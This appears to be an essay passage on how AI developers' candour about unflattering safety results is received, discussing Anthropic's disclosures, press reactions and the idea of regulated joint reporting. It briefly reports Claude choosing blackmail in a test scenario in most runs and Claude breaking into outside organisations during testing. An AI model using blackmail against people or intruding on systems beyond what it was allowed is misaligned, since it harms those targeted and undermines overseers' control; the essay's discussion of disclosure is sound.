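If people judge developers by their headlines, a company that publishes an unflattering finding may look more dangerous than one that never ran the test or didn't publish the result. After Anthropic published its May 2025 system card, the public had a blackmail figure for Claude but none from the same test for other companies' models. Fortune pointed out at the time that Anthropic, unlike some other leading AI companies, had released its new models with a full safety report.

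Candour can also make people suspicious of a company's motives. In *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Constellation Research asked whether the July disclosure was a real worry or marketing, and quoted an analyst who mocked it as a boast that Anthropic had outdone OpenAI. TechSpot described the August update as a "mea culpa" in "classic corpo-speak". Some suspicion is fair, because a reputation for powerful models is commercially valuable and Anthropic ended its July report with a list of differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of which flattered Anthropic.

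Silence would have been worse for the people affected, because the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins and might never have learned of them. Disclosure also led to further discoveries. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had reported its own incident, then urged other developers to search theirs. If OpenAI had stayed silent to avoid bad headlines, Anthropic might have kept running tests with the same fault.

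Disclosing quickly has drawbacks too. Anthropic says it missed a fourth incident and judged Claude's beliefs prematurely partly because it wanted to report the incidents soon. It could have published the facts just as fast and waited to explain the cause until it had finished investigating. That would have told the affected organisations and other developers what they needed to know, without giving journalists a reassuring explanation that Anthropic later had to withdraw.

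A developer can also make a finding harder to distort by putting the condition in the same sentence as the number, though a headline writer could still cut the condition. For the 2025 test, the developer could have written, "In an invented scenario that left it no good options, the model chose blackmail in 84 of every 100 runs."

When only one company publishes risk findings, it can look less safe than its competitors, and better wording won't fix that. Testing several companies' models at once, as Anthropic did in its follow-up on blackmail, helps more because readers can see whether a problem is specific to one product or common to the technology. A regulator could go further and require every frontier developer to report the same tests at the same time, so that no company could look safer by staying silent.
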